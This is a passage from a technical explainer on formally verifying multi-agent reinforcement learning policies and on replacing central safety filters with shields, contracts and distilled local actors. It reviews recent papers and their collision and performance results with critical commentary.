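The overlap between the ranges in the first row doesn't mean that the robot is unsafe, because the ranges don't include which scores occur at the same reading. "Forward" scores −0.2 only at a reading of 1.4, where "left" scores 0.4. Splitting the readings into halves narrows the ranges enough to prove the requirement for each half, and so for the whole set.

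Ranges of this kind contain every possible output and usually some impossible ones. They prove safety only if they do not overlap the forbidden set. The survey's formal definition covers only the opposite case, where the ranges lie entirely inside the forbidden set and so prove a violation.

The check needs no model of how the robot moves, which is why single-decision methods are the most mature. For the same reason, it can't rule out that the robot arrives at the obstacle too fast to turn, or that another robot hits it from the side. For that, the verifier has to prove a statement about trajectories:

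for every starting state s_0 in a set X_0 and every time t ≥ 0, s_t is not an unsafe state.

This requires the full loop, including f and g. It also compounds the overestimates, because each step's range of possible states is calculated from one that was already too wide.

Marzari and colleagues also separate formal guarantees, which cover every case in the set, from probabilistic ones, which concern how likely or common violations are. Some probabilistic methods estimate these quantities by sampling, while others compute them exactly from a probabilistic model, as in the Dec-Tiger example above.

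*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) uses exact model checking. In one of its games, three trained agents collect coins on a small grid. Gross's program listed the 199 states that these agents could reach and computed a 36% probability of a collision in 47 seconds. For a full battle between two agents in a Pokémon game, the program did not finish within 24 hours. The agents see the entire state and have no memory, so they avoid the two main difficulties of decentralised teams.

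### How hard the exact answer is

Checking even a single decision is NP-hard for common networks, so no known method is fast in every case, and none can exist unless P = NP. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. For any fixed choice of which neurons pass on their inputs, the network is a linear function. But 100 neurons have up to 2^100 such combinations, and in the worst case a verifier must work through an exponential number of them.

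Measuring how much of X leads to a forbidden action is harder still. It is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle rather than finding one. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map every unsafe input of a small aircraft collision-avoidance network. A probabilistic method found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

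### Agents with memory

A recurrent actor uses a memory vector and the latest observation to choose its action, so a verifier has to consider every memory the actor might have at that moment. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) do this for the agents and their environment together in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*. In their model, each agent receives an observation that depends on the global state, and its action depends on all its observations so far. The environment may then move to any state in a given set. The model is close to a Dec-POMDP, but it specifies only which outcomes are possible, without their probabilities.

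Requirements on the global state, such as "the pole always stays within this angle", are written in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. An algorithm can always determine whether a requirement holds over a fixed number of steps, provided that the networks and the environment are both piecewise linear. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable: no algorithm can answer every such question correctly, because a recurrent network can imitate any computer program.

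A small network from their paper shows what memory adds to the difficulty. It receives two numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 at each step and updates its memory m, which starts at 0, by

m_new = max(0, y₁ − y₂ + m), with y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y₂ = x₁ + x₂.

Suppose the requirement is that m never exceeds 2. A verifier that tracks only the separate ranges of y₁ and y₂ must allow m to grow by 1 at each step, because y₁ can be as high as 1 and y₂ as low as 0. Its upper bound on m is 2 after two steps and 3 after three, so it can't prove the requirement beyond the second step. In fact, y₁ is never larger than y₂, so m always stays at 0. An exact method, which keeps the equations linking these quantities, can prove this but takes much longer on a large network.

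Hosseini and colleagues therefore try ranges first and use the exact method only where the ranges fail. For requirements without a time limit, they look for an invariant, a set of states and memories that includes every starting point and that no single step can leave. If every state in the invariant is safe, the system is safe forever.

| Task | Recurrent layers of each actor | Requirement | Time needed |
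|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Two of 16 units | Pole and cart stay within limits forever | 5 to 12 seconds |
| Balancing a pole | One of 32 units | The same | Two of four checks unfinished after 10,000 seconds |
| Landing a spacecraft | Two of 32 units | Tilt is below a limit at step 10 | 396 to 553 seconds |
| Two or four agents moving to landmarks | Two of 8 units | First agent reaches a landmark, over at most 9 steps | Grows almost exponentially with the number of steps |

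The proof in the first row covers unlimited time and was obtained within seconds, but it applies to a piecewise-linear approximation of the nonlinear equations of motion. The longest checks that didn't rely on an invariant covered 20 steps of a swinging pendulum, and some of these were unfinished after 10,000 seconds. An agent that reads a sign and uses the information 50 steps later is well beyond that range. The team experiment is also easier than typical decentralised execution because every agent observes the positions of all the others.

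In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) forgo verifying whole trajectories so that they can handle larger memories. They fix one observation and ask which actions the agent might take given any feasible memory. A memory is feasible if some actual history could have produced it. In the small network above, 0 is the only feasible memory, and a verifier that allowed for others could report a danger that can never arise.

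Their method, RNN-ProVe, works as follows.

1. During training, record each memory vector together with the global state in which it occurred.
2. Train a classifier to recognise which memories are feasible in which states.
3. Choose a state to check, draw memory vectors at random, and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Run the actor on each accepted memory with the observation for that state, and count how often it chooses a forbidden action.

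The classifier receives the global state, but only the verifier uses the classifier, so the actors remain decentralised. A standard statistical bound gives the required number of samples. For 99.9% confidence and a total error of at most 5 percentage points, with a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time, verification needs about 10,400 accepted memories and the same number of examples to test the classifier.

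| Task | Memory units | Violations with unfiltered memories | Violations with RNN-ProVe | Slower method with the same classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4×4 grid | 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% (± 1.0) | 1.43% in 216 seconds |
| Navigation, 8×8 grid | 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% (± 1.05) | 13.01% in 1,051 seconds |
| Navigation, 16×16 grid | 12 | 4.94% | 0.79% (± 2.61) | Unfinished after 45 minutes |
| Two agents pushing a box, 10×10 grid | 16 | – | 1.18% (± 1.76) | – |
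| Two agents pushing a box, 20×20 grid | 32 | – | 1.73% (± 2.12) | – |

RNN-ProVe took less than 0.05 seconds to produce each of these results. The comparison with unfiltered memories shows how badly infeasible memories can distort a check. In the last three rows, however, the margin of error is larger than the estimate, so the agents might violate the requirement in no cases or in more than 2.9% of them.

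The percentages measure a share of the space of memory vectors, not how often a deployed agent would fail, and an agent may spend nearly all its time in a small part of that space. With finitely many observations and actions, the memories an agent can reach are single points with no volume, so almost every randomly drawn memory that the classifier accepts only resembles one the agent can reach. The stated margins also assume that the classifier is as accurate on random vectors as on memories recorded in training, which is doubtful.

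### Several agents

Marzari and Marchesini count a team as violating its requirement if at least one agent violates its own, which lets them check the agents separately. This definition suits the box-pushing task, where each agent standing in front of the box must push. They report the worst agent's violation rate, which can understate the team's. If two agents each fail in 1.7% of cases, the team could fail in up to 3.4%.

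Checking each agent separately doesn't work when the requirement concerns a combination of actions. In Dec-Tiger, each agent acts correctly if, after five sounds, it opens the door opposite the side most of them came from, even when the two agents then open different doors. Only a check of both agents together can find that violation. Marzari and colleagues list when agent-by-agent checks are sufficient among the field's open problems.

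Collisions are an intermediate case, because each one involves just two agents. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) uses this fact in an early method for proving that teams controlled by neural networks avoid collisions. Calculating forward from the starting positions works badly for such teams, because an agent may pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and a verifier that encloses both routes in one simple shape also encloses the obstacle between them.

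Their verifier therefore works backwards from the collision. It finds a region containing every position of one agent relative to the other from which the two policies would produce a collision at the next step. If that region lies entirely inside the set of positions that already count as collisions, agents that are apart cannot collide at the next step. The same holds at every later step, so agents that start apart never collide, however long they run.

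Verifying two agents trained to imitate an established avoidance rule took 11 seconds, but did not prove the pair safe everywhere. Although the networks imitated the rule with little error, the verification found relative positions from which the agents might collide. Simulations confirmed that some of these positions were dangerous. The others may be safe, because the method overestimates the set of unsafe positions.

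Dong and colleagues also ran the calculation for up to ten agents, at 200 to 320 seconds per pair. Ten agents form 45 pairs, which would take up to four hours in sequence or minutes in parallel. These agents had not learned to avoid each other, so the experiment measures the calculation's speed and is not evidence of safety. All the actors were memoryless and received the positions and velocities of the entire team with bounded noise. The researchers left the case of agents with only local observations to future work.

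### Verifying a decision tree instead of the network

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) avoid the complexity of neural networks by verifying a simpler copy in the form of a decision tree. The tree chooses an action by checking a series of conditions, such as whether the nearest target is within a certain distance. A program can translate these conditions directly into the rules of a finite model.

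In the task, five drones on a 20×20 grid have 200 steps to capture three targets, and they exchange messages drawn from 128 possible codes. The procedure had five steps.

1. Record 100,000 decisions by the networks and train trees to reproduce them. On new examples, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time.
2. Translate the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that computes exact probabilities.
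3. Model two drones at a time to keep the calculation small, and represent the others by statistics from 1,000 simulated episodes.
4. Add up the collision probabilities of the ten pairs. The sum is an upper limit on the probability that any pair collides, provided that the figure for each pair is correct.
5. Run the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and compare the results.

PRISM computed a collision probability of 0.3%, below the permitted 1%. The model met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The calculation took 52 minutes for five drones and nearly four hours for seven.

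The proofs apply to the model, which combines the trees with estimated behaviour for the neighbouring drones. Farooq and Iqbal say they don't claim that the model's estimates are conservative. Their evidence about the original networks comes only from sampling.

| Requirement | Tree model | Original networks, sampled | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
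| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 |
| Drones keep their minimum separation | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 |
| Team captures at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 |
| Team captures all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 |
| Team makes a coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 |

The paper's summary gives a deviation of less than 0.6 percentage points for the safety properties, but the largest deviation is 0.6. The comparison also covers only three of the five properties, omitting deadlock and loss of contact between drones. The networks were safer than the tree model on all three, but the method does not guarantee this.

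A deviation of 0.6 percentage points is also large for an event as rare as a collision. Networks that collided in 0.9% of episodes would be within that deviation of the tree model's 0.3%, but they would collide three times as often.

Farooq and Iqbal do prove one link between the tree and the network. If the two disagree on a share ε of decisions and an episode lasts H steps, the network's failure probability is at most

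(the tree's failure probability) + H·ε.

With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the bound is 4.2. No probability can exceed 1, so the bound is useless here, as they acknowledge. H·ε is the average number of disagreements in an episode, and the bound covers the case where each one causes a crash. To guarantee the 1% limit this way, a tree with a collision probability of 0.3% would have to match the network on 99.9965% of decisions.

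The errors in the neighbour statistics are another weak point. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal estimate that these errors could total 1.68 percentage points across the 21 pairs. They describe this total as still below the 1% limit, but it exceeds that limit.

The trees may also use information that the drones lack. Their most common test is on the distance to the nearest target, which the model computes from the true positions, although a drone senses targets only within two cells. Conversely, the original actors were trained with a version of MAPPO that has recurrent memory, while the trees' record of the past is little more than the last five actions and rewards.

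The networks collided in only about 0.2% of the 10,000 episodes, which supports the 1% collision limit even without the tree. The tree gives engineers rules they can inspect and a model they can recompute for other starting positions without retraining anything. Even with the tree, the evidence about the networks comes from sampling and isn't a proof.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof can be correct and still give false assurance if its observation model is wrong. The 5.2% figure for Dec-Tiger assumes a hearing accuracy of 85%. At 75%, the agents open different doors in 18.6% of episodes. A verifier can allow for this by proving that the rate of opening different doors is at most 18.6% for any accuracy between 75% and 85%. This bound is weaker but holds under more conditions. It still assumes that the two agents' errors are independent, which would be false if an echo affected both.

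A proof about a team depends on the policies of all its members. If an operator replaces a Dec-Tiger agent that listens five times with one that listens three times, the old proof no longer applies, although neither agent is faulty. A verifier could instead allow an agent's partner to follow any policy, but then it could prove almost nothing, because the partner might open the tiger's door immediately.

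A compromise is to specify what each agent may assume about the others. Farooq and Iqbal suggest contracts such as "a drone sends a warning with probability at least 0.9 when another is within distance 3". Each developer would prove that their own drone keeps the contract, and a separate proof would show that drones that keep the contract are safe together. Farooq and Iqbal have not yet built this into their method.

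Finally, a verifier checks only the written requirements, and agents can meet a safety requirement without doing their task. For example, Dec-Tiger agents can avoid opening different doors by listening forever, and drones can avoid colliding by never taking off. Geng and colleagues therefore use a braking requirement with two parts: the car must not hit the vehicle ahead, and it must stop within a set distance of it. Without the second part, a car that never moved would pass. Missing requirements are harder to spot when the resulting behaviour is less absurd, but people who watch the agents in test episodes may notice a problem that no written requirement covers.

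## Replacing central safety mechanisms that will be absent at deployment

Developers sometimes train a team of agents with a central safety program that won't be available once the agents act alone. The effect of removing it depends on what it did. A cost critic guides training by estimating future safety costs, such as collisions. An action filter replaces dangerous actions that the agents propose before they act.

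Suppose two robots reach a narrow crossing at the same time, and each can enter or wait. A central filter receives their proposed actions and makes robot 2 wait if both robots propose to enter. After training, each robot independently proposes to enter 90% of the time.

| What runs alongside the actors | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|
| Cost critic and filter | 0% |
| Filter only | 0% |
| Cost critic only | 81% |
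| Neither | 81% |

Removing the cost critic does not change the behaviour, because no critic appears in the trajectory formula. The filter F does appear, because the environment responds to the filtered action F(s, a), which makes the transition probability T(s, F(s, a), s′). Removing F therefore changes the behaviour immediately.

The filter also helped to produce the dangerous proposals. If robot 1 enters, robot 2 ends up waiting whatever it proposes, and if robot 1 waits, robot 2 gets across only by proposing to enter. Proposing to enter is therefore never worse for either robot. Training pushes both towards always proposing to enter, and they never experience a collision that would correct this.

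Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, measured this effect with three simulated robots crossing an arena with four obstacles. They trained the robots with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning method, while a filter prevented every collision. Without the filter, the trained robots collided in 98% of episodes.

### Limiting the average safety cost

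Constrained training aims to make the actors themselves safe. The designer defines a cost, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a limit d. In the standard form described by Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, training maximises the expected reward J_R while keeping the expected total cost J_C at or below d. Most methods combine the two into

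L = J_R − λ(J_C − d),

where λ is a price on cost that can't be negative. Training alternates between two updates:

1. Make actions more likely if their combined advantage, A^R − λA^C, is positive. A^R is the usual reward advantage, and A^C is positive for actions that cost more than expected.
2. Raise λ if the measured cost exceeds d, and lower it otherwise.

The cost critic supplies the cost advantage, A^C. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) uses one global reward critic and separate cost critics for each agent, and updates the agents one at a time in random order. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) adds a central cost critic to a MAPPO-style method, along with local critics that estimate each agent's share of the cost. A cost critic that receives only the state can be biased in the same way as a state-only reward critic, and may give agents too little credit for checking for hazards.

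The limit applies to an average, so even when training meets it exactly, with d = 0.01 the crossing robots may collide in 1% of episodes. If the limit lowers the achievable reward, the optimal policy uses the whole allowance. Discounting can loosen the limit. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a collision, so the same limit permits such collisions in 2.7% of episodes.

The average may also cover many versions of the actors. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves that the long-run average cost during training meets the limit if λ grows slowly enough. But training could alternate between actors that collide in 2% of episodes and actors that never collide, and the developer might deploy the ones that collide.

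A limit of zero would rule out collisions in principle, because a non-negative cost can average zero only if it almost never occurs, but the program can only estimate the cost from a finite number of episodes. Kushwaha and colleagues also describe stricter requirements, such as limiting the average cost of the worst few percent of episodes or limiting the cost at every step. They note that designers often enforce limits at every step with an external mechanism such as a filter, which brings back the problem of replacing that mechanism.

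### Early work with verified abstract models

One early approach was to verify a simplified model centrally and then build the resulting restrictions into each robot's choices. In *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies*, Riley, Calinescu and colleagues (2021) at the University of York and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) tried this with two simulated robots patrolling a nuclear plant. They reduced the plant to six rooms and attached battery use and radiation risk to the routes. The model checker PRISM found a joint policy that met limits on both, and the robots then learned in a detailed simulator within that policy's restrictions.

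The restricted robots kept enough battery from very early in training. Unrestricted robots took more than 150 of the 200 training episodes to learn to complete their patrols consistently, and their final policy still broke the battery limit. The guarantee covers only the simplified model, and Riley and colleagues accept that the restrictions may exclude the best policy.

### Shields that use each agent's own observations

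A shield is a filter that permits only actions from which the system can stay safe. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) splits a central shield into local ones that keep running after training and need no communication.

1. Build a finite model that lists which states can follow each joint action, and mark the unsafe states.
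2. Forbid every joint action that could lead to an unsafe state. If a state has no permitted action left, mark it unsafe too, and repeat until nothing changes. This gives the central shield.
3. For each state, choose a set of actions for each agent so that every combination is permitted.
4. For each observation, permit an agent only the actions that are in its sets for all the states that could produce that observation.
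5. If some observation leaves an agent with no action, change the choices in step 3.

At the crossing, the central shield only forbids the two robots from entering together. Step 3 can then let robot 1 enter freely and make robot 2 wait, or the reverse. If robot 2 can see whether robot 1 is there, it only has to wait when robot 1 is.

The choices in step 3 must be compatible across states. In an example from the paper, two agents must pick the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. Fixing agent 2's action works because agent 1 can adapt, but if agent 1's action is fixed, agent 2 can't know how to respond. A simple algorithm may make the wrong choice, so Melcer and colleagues also use a SAT solver, which searches for a solution to a large set of logical constraints.

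The shields prevent every unsafe state if the model includes everything that can happen in the real task and every agent obeys its shield. The test task, Flashlight, has two agents that must move at every step on a grid and normally see only adjacent squares. A flashlight reveals the other agent up to five squares away for one step, then has to recharge. The table shows average discounted rewards on a 6×6 grid with random starting positions.

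| Recharge time in steps | Local shield, no memory | Local shield, one step of memory | Local shield, two steps of memory | Central shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 |

Agents with shields had no safety violations, while those without had between five and seven per 100 episodes. The central shield reduced reward only slightly, so most of the loss under local shields comes from missing information rather than from the safety requirement. Memory recovers much of the lost reward, because an agent that has just seen its partner can narrow down where the partner could be now. But computing the shield took 273 seconds with two steps of memory, compared with 3 seconds with one.

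A local shield can help agents learn. On a 10×10 grid with a two-step recharge, agents with a local shield and one step of memory scored 57.2, compared with 16.9 for agents with the central shield, although the central shield's scores varied widely between runs. To explain a similar result in another task, Melcer and colleagues suggest that a central shield confuses decentralised learners, since it may allow an action at one moment and block it at another for reasons the agent can't observe.

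### Local shields with jointly certified contracts

Some local shields permit an action only if it is safe whatever the other agents do. At the crossing, this rule would make both robots wait forever. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses an equivalent example to motivate contracts, which give each agent an obligation that the others may rely on. A contract that obliges robot 2 to stay out of the crossing would allow robot 1 to enter.

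Obligations can also refer to time. For example, "Robot 2 stays out until robot 1 has left" would let both robots cross. The experiments searched only for simpler obligations.

1. Write the team's safety requirement in temporal logic and propose one obligation for each agent.
2. Check that the obligations together imply the requirement.
3. Combine the environment model with monitors that track whether each obligation still holds.
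4. Find the combined states in which every agent can have a non-empty set of actions such that all combinations lead to another state in the group. Start with all states that break no obligation and remove those that fail until nothing changes. If the starting state remains, the contract is certified.

Each agent's set of actions becomes its local shield. The agents' obligations may depend on each other, because step 4 checks them all at once. During training, a separate algorithm tries different contracts between episodes and favours those that earn the team more reward. It uses only certified contracts, so this search can't weaken the safety guarantee.

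Adalat and colleagues prove that every episode is safe if the finite model is exact for this purpose and the agents stay within their shields. For decentralised use, each agent must also be able to work out its own permitted actions from the contract and its observation history. For example, robot 2 can't act on an obligation to wait until robot 1 has left if it can't tell when robot 1 leaves. The paper also proves that the method can retain the best safe policy, but only if some certified contract permits that policy and the agents can observe the full state.

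The experiments covered six tasks, with three training runs per method. The search examined up to 12,001 candidate contracts per task and certified between 1 and 390. In three tasks, the chosen requirement allowed no ordinary local shield. One was Pressure Plate, where two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs to the goal. The runner must always have a way back until someone reaches the goal. The substitute shield made no assumptions about the door-holders, so it kept the runner out of the doorways. A contract that obliged the door-holders to stay on their plates allowed the runner to go through.

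Where ordinary local shields were available, contracts raised the reward close to that of a centrally controlled, shielded team. These results measure reward under shields that are safe by construction, so they don't test whether the finite models match real robots.

### Distilling the filter into the actors

The local shields keep running at deployment. Gadipudi and colleagues instead train the actors to behave as a central filter would, then remove the filter. The filter needs every robot's position and proposed action, and with 20 robots it takes 16.9 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond control step. A local actor takes 0.6 milliseconds, regardless of team size. Training has four parts.

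1. Run the team with the filter on, and record the actions that the robots carried out.
2. Train the critics and actors only on those actions, so that a dangerous proposal never gets credit for the safe action that replaced it.
3. Create artificial states in which robots are close to a collision, which filtered training rarely reaches, and compute the filter's response to a standard steering rule in each.
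4. Train each actor to reproduce its part of that response from its local observation.

The deployed actor receives only its own readings and information about robots and obstacles within its sensing range. The table compares versions of the method after the researchers removed the filter. Episodes continued after a collision.

| Training method | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots | Goals reached, 16 robots |
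|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Executed actions only | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Copying the filter only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| Full method | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

All versions trained with three robots. The improvement clearly came from copying the filter in artificial states, which also lowered the share of goals reached by about six percentage points. Some of that loss is due to the filter itself, since robots using it reach only 95% of goals in these scenes. An alternative that penalises robots whenever the filter intervenes did much worse, with collisions in 44% of episodes and 11% of goals reached.

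With local sensing, the full method had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. The paper's summary describes these as multi-agent episodes, but 600 of them had a single robot. Each trained policy ran for only 100 episodes, so any one policy could still have a failure rate of up to 3%.

### From training loss to safety

Let h be the distance between a robot and an obstacle, or between two robots, minus the distance at which they touch and a safety margin ρ. A collision requires h < −ρ. The filter allows h to shrink no faster than αh, where α is a constant. If the unfiltered actors exceed this rate by ν_t at step t, then

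h_{t+1} ≥ (1 − αΔt) h_t − Δt ν_t,

where Δt is the length of a step. Because the factor (1 − αΔt) is below 1, the effect of each error fades. If ν never exceeds a value ν̄, and the robots start outside the margin, h never falls below −ν̄/α, however long they run. They therefore can't collide if ν̄ is below αρ. In the experiments, α was 3 per second and ρ was 0.075 metres for obstacles, so a robot could always exceed the permitted closing speed by almost 0.225 metres per second without hitting one.

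The training loss L is the average squared difference between the actors' actions and the filter's, on a scale where top speed is 1. For n active robots with top speed u, the probability of a particular collision at any one step is at most

C / (αρ)² · ( k·u·√(nL) + ε )².

Here k is 1 for obstacles and √2 for pairs of robots, and ε measures how far the filter's own responses break its constraints. C is a limit on how much more often the deployed robots visit any kind of state than training sampled it. The bound assumes that such a limit exists and that the robots set their velocity directly.

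The published measurements show how loose this bound is. For five robots with local sensing, L was 0.012 and u was 2 metres per second. Even with C = 1 and ε = 0, the bound for an obstacle is about 4.7, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. Using the measured size of ν instead of the loss gives about 5% per step, which adds up to 100% within about 20 steps. The robots collided in 0.7% of episodes. The evidence that collisions are rare comes from these tests, though the theory does explain why small errors don't accumulate.

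Gadipudi and colleagues audited 75 trained policies by running each without the filter for 100 episodes. The inequality linking the actors' errors to ν held in all 68 million cases they checked. For the 21 policies that set velocity directly, the inequality for h also held at every step before the first collision, and all 724 collisions followed a build-up of errors larger than the margin.

These inequalities are theorems, so the audit mainly confirms that the program matches the mathematics. It doesn't show that the 75 policies are safe, and some collided in nearly every episode. More usefully, the policies with lower loss among the 21 tended to collide less (rank correlation 0.86). However, the 21 included very poor policies trained by other methods, which makes a strong correlation easier to obtain.

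The audit also shows why the condition on C matters. The policy that collided in 0.7% of episodes with five robots collided in 16.3% with sixteen, although its training loss was the same. A larger team reaches crowded states that training rarely sampled.

### The quadrotor flights

The researchers then flew groups of three or five small quadrotors at a fixed height without a filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other, two drones touched in a narrow opening because the policy had steered them together, not because they flew inaccurately. Nine of the ten flights with local sensing succeeded, including both flights with five drones.

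Motion-capture cameras supplied the positions, and a ground computer removed those outside each drone's sensing range before running that drone's actor. The flights therefore tested the actors with local information but not with onboard sensors. Even if all 18 flights were independent tests of one policy, one failure among them would rule out only failure rates above about 24%.

The bound above doesn't cover these policies because they control acceleration. A version for acceleration exists, but the error from acting in discrete steps can use up most of the safety margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues rely on measurements instead.

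### When local information is too poor

The loss of performance depends heavily on what each agent can sense. In the distillation experiments, local sensing reduced performance only slightly because each robot could sense every other robot close enough for the filter to restrict its next action. For two robots that set their velocity directly, the researchers' condition requires a sensing range of at least 2.39 metres, and they used 2.5. In Flashlight, by contrast, an unseen partner could be two squares away and about to move into the same square as the agent.

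A local actor doesn't have to reproduce the filter exactly. The filter's response for one robot can depend on where its neighbour intends to go, which the robot may not know. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that some copying error is then unavoidable, but that two robots still can't collide if each satisfies its own half of the shared constraint closely enough. This makes the robots more cautious than necessary at times, because each must do its half even when its neighbour might have given way.

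Caution may not be enough at the crossing. Suppose neither robot can detect the other, they share no clock, and each may arrive at any time. If robot 1 enters with probability p and robot 2 with probability q when they arrive together, they collide with probability pq. That probability is zero only if one of them never enters when both arrive together. Since that robot can't tell whether it is alone, it must also wait when it is alone, and so it waits forever. No training method or shield can change this.

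A small amount of extra information can solve the problem. With synchronised clocks, the robots could enter in alternate time slots, as long as each clears the crossing within its slot. A sensor that detects the other robot early enough would also work. Otherwise, the operator has to keep some central control, such as a traffic light, or accept a known collision rate.

Melcer and colleagues note that no algorithm can determine in every case whether safe local rules exist when agents receive different observations. If a search for local shields fails, a search with a longer memory or a more detailed model may still find them. Even when a search succeeds, the agents may perform poorly. In the largest Flashlight task, with a four-step recharge, locally shielded agents with one step of memory were safe but scored −55.1, against 38.9 with a central shield. A designer therefore has to measure both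 safety and task performance under a local shield.
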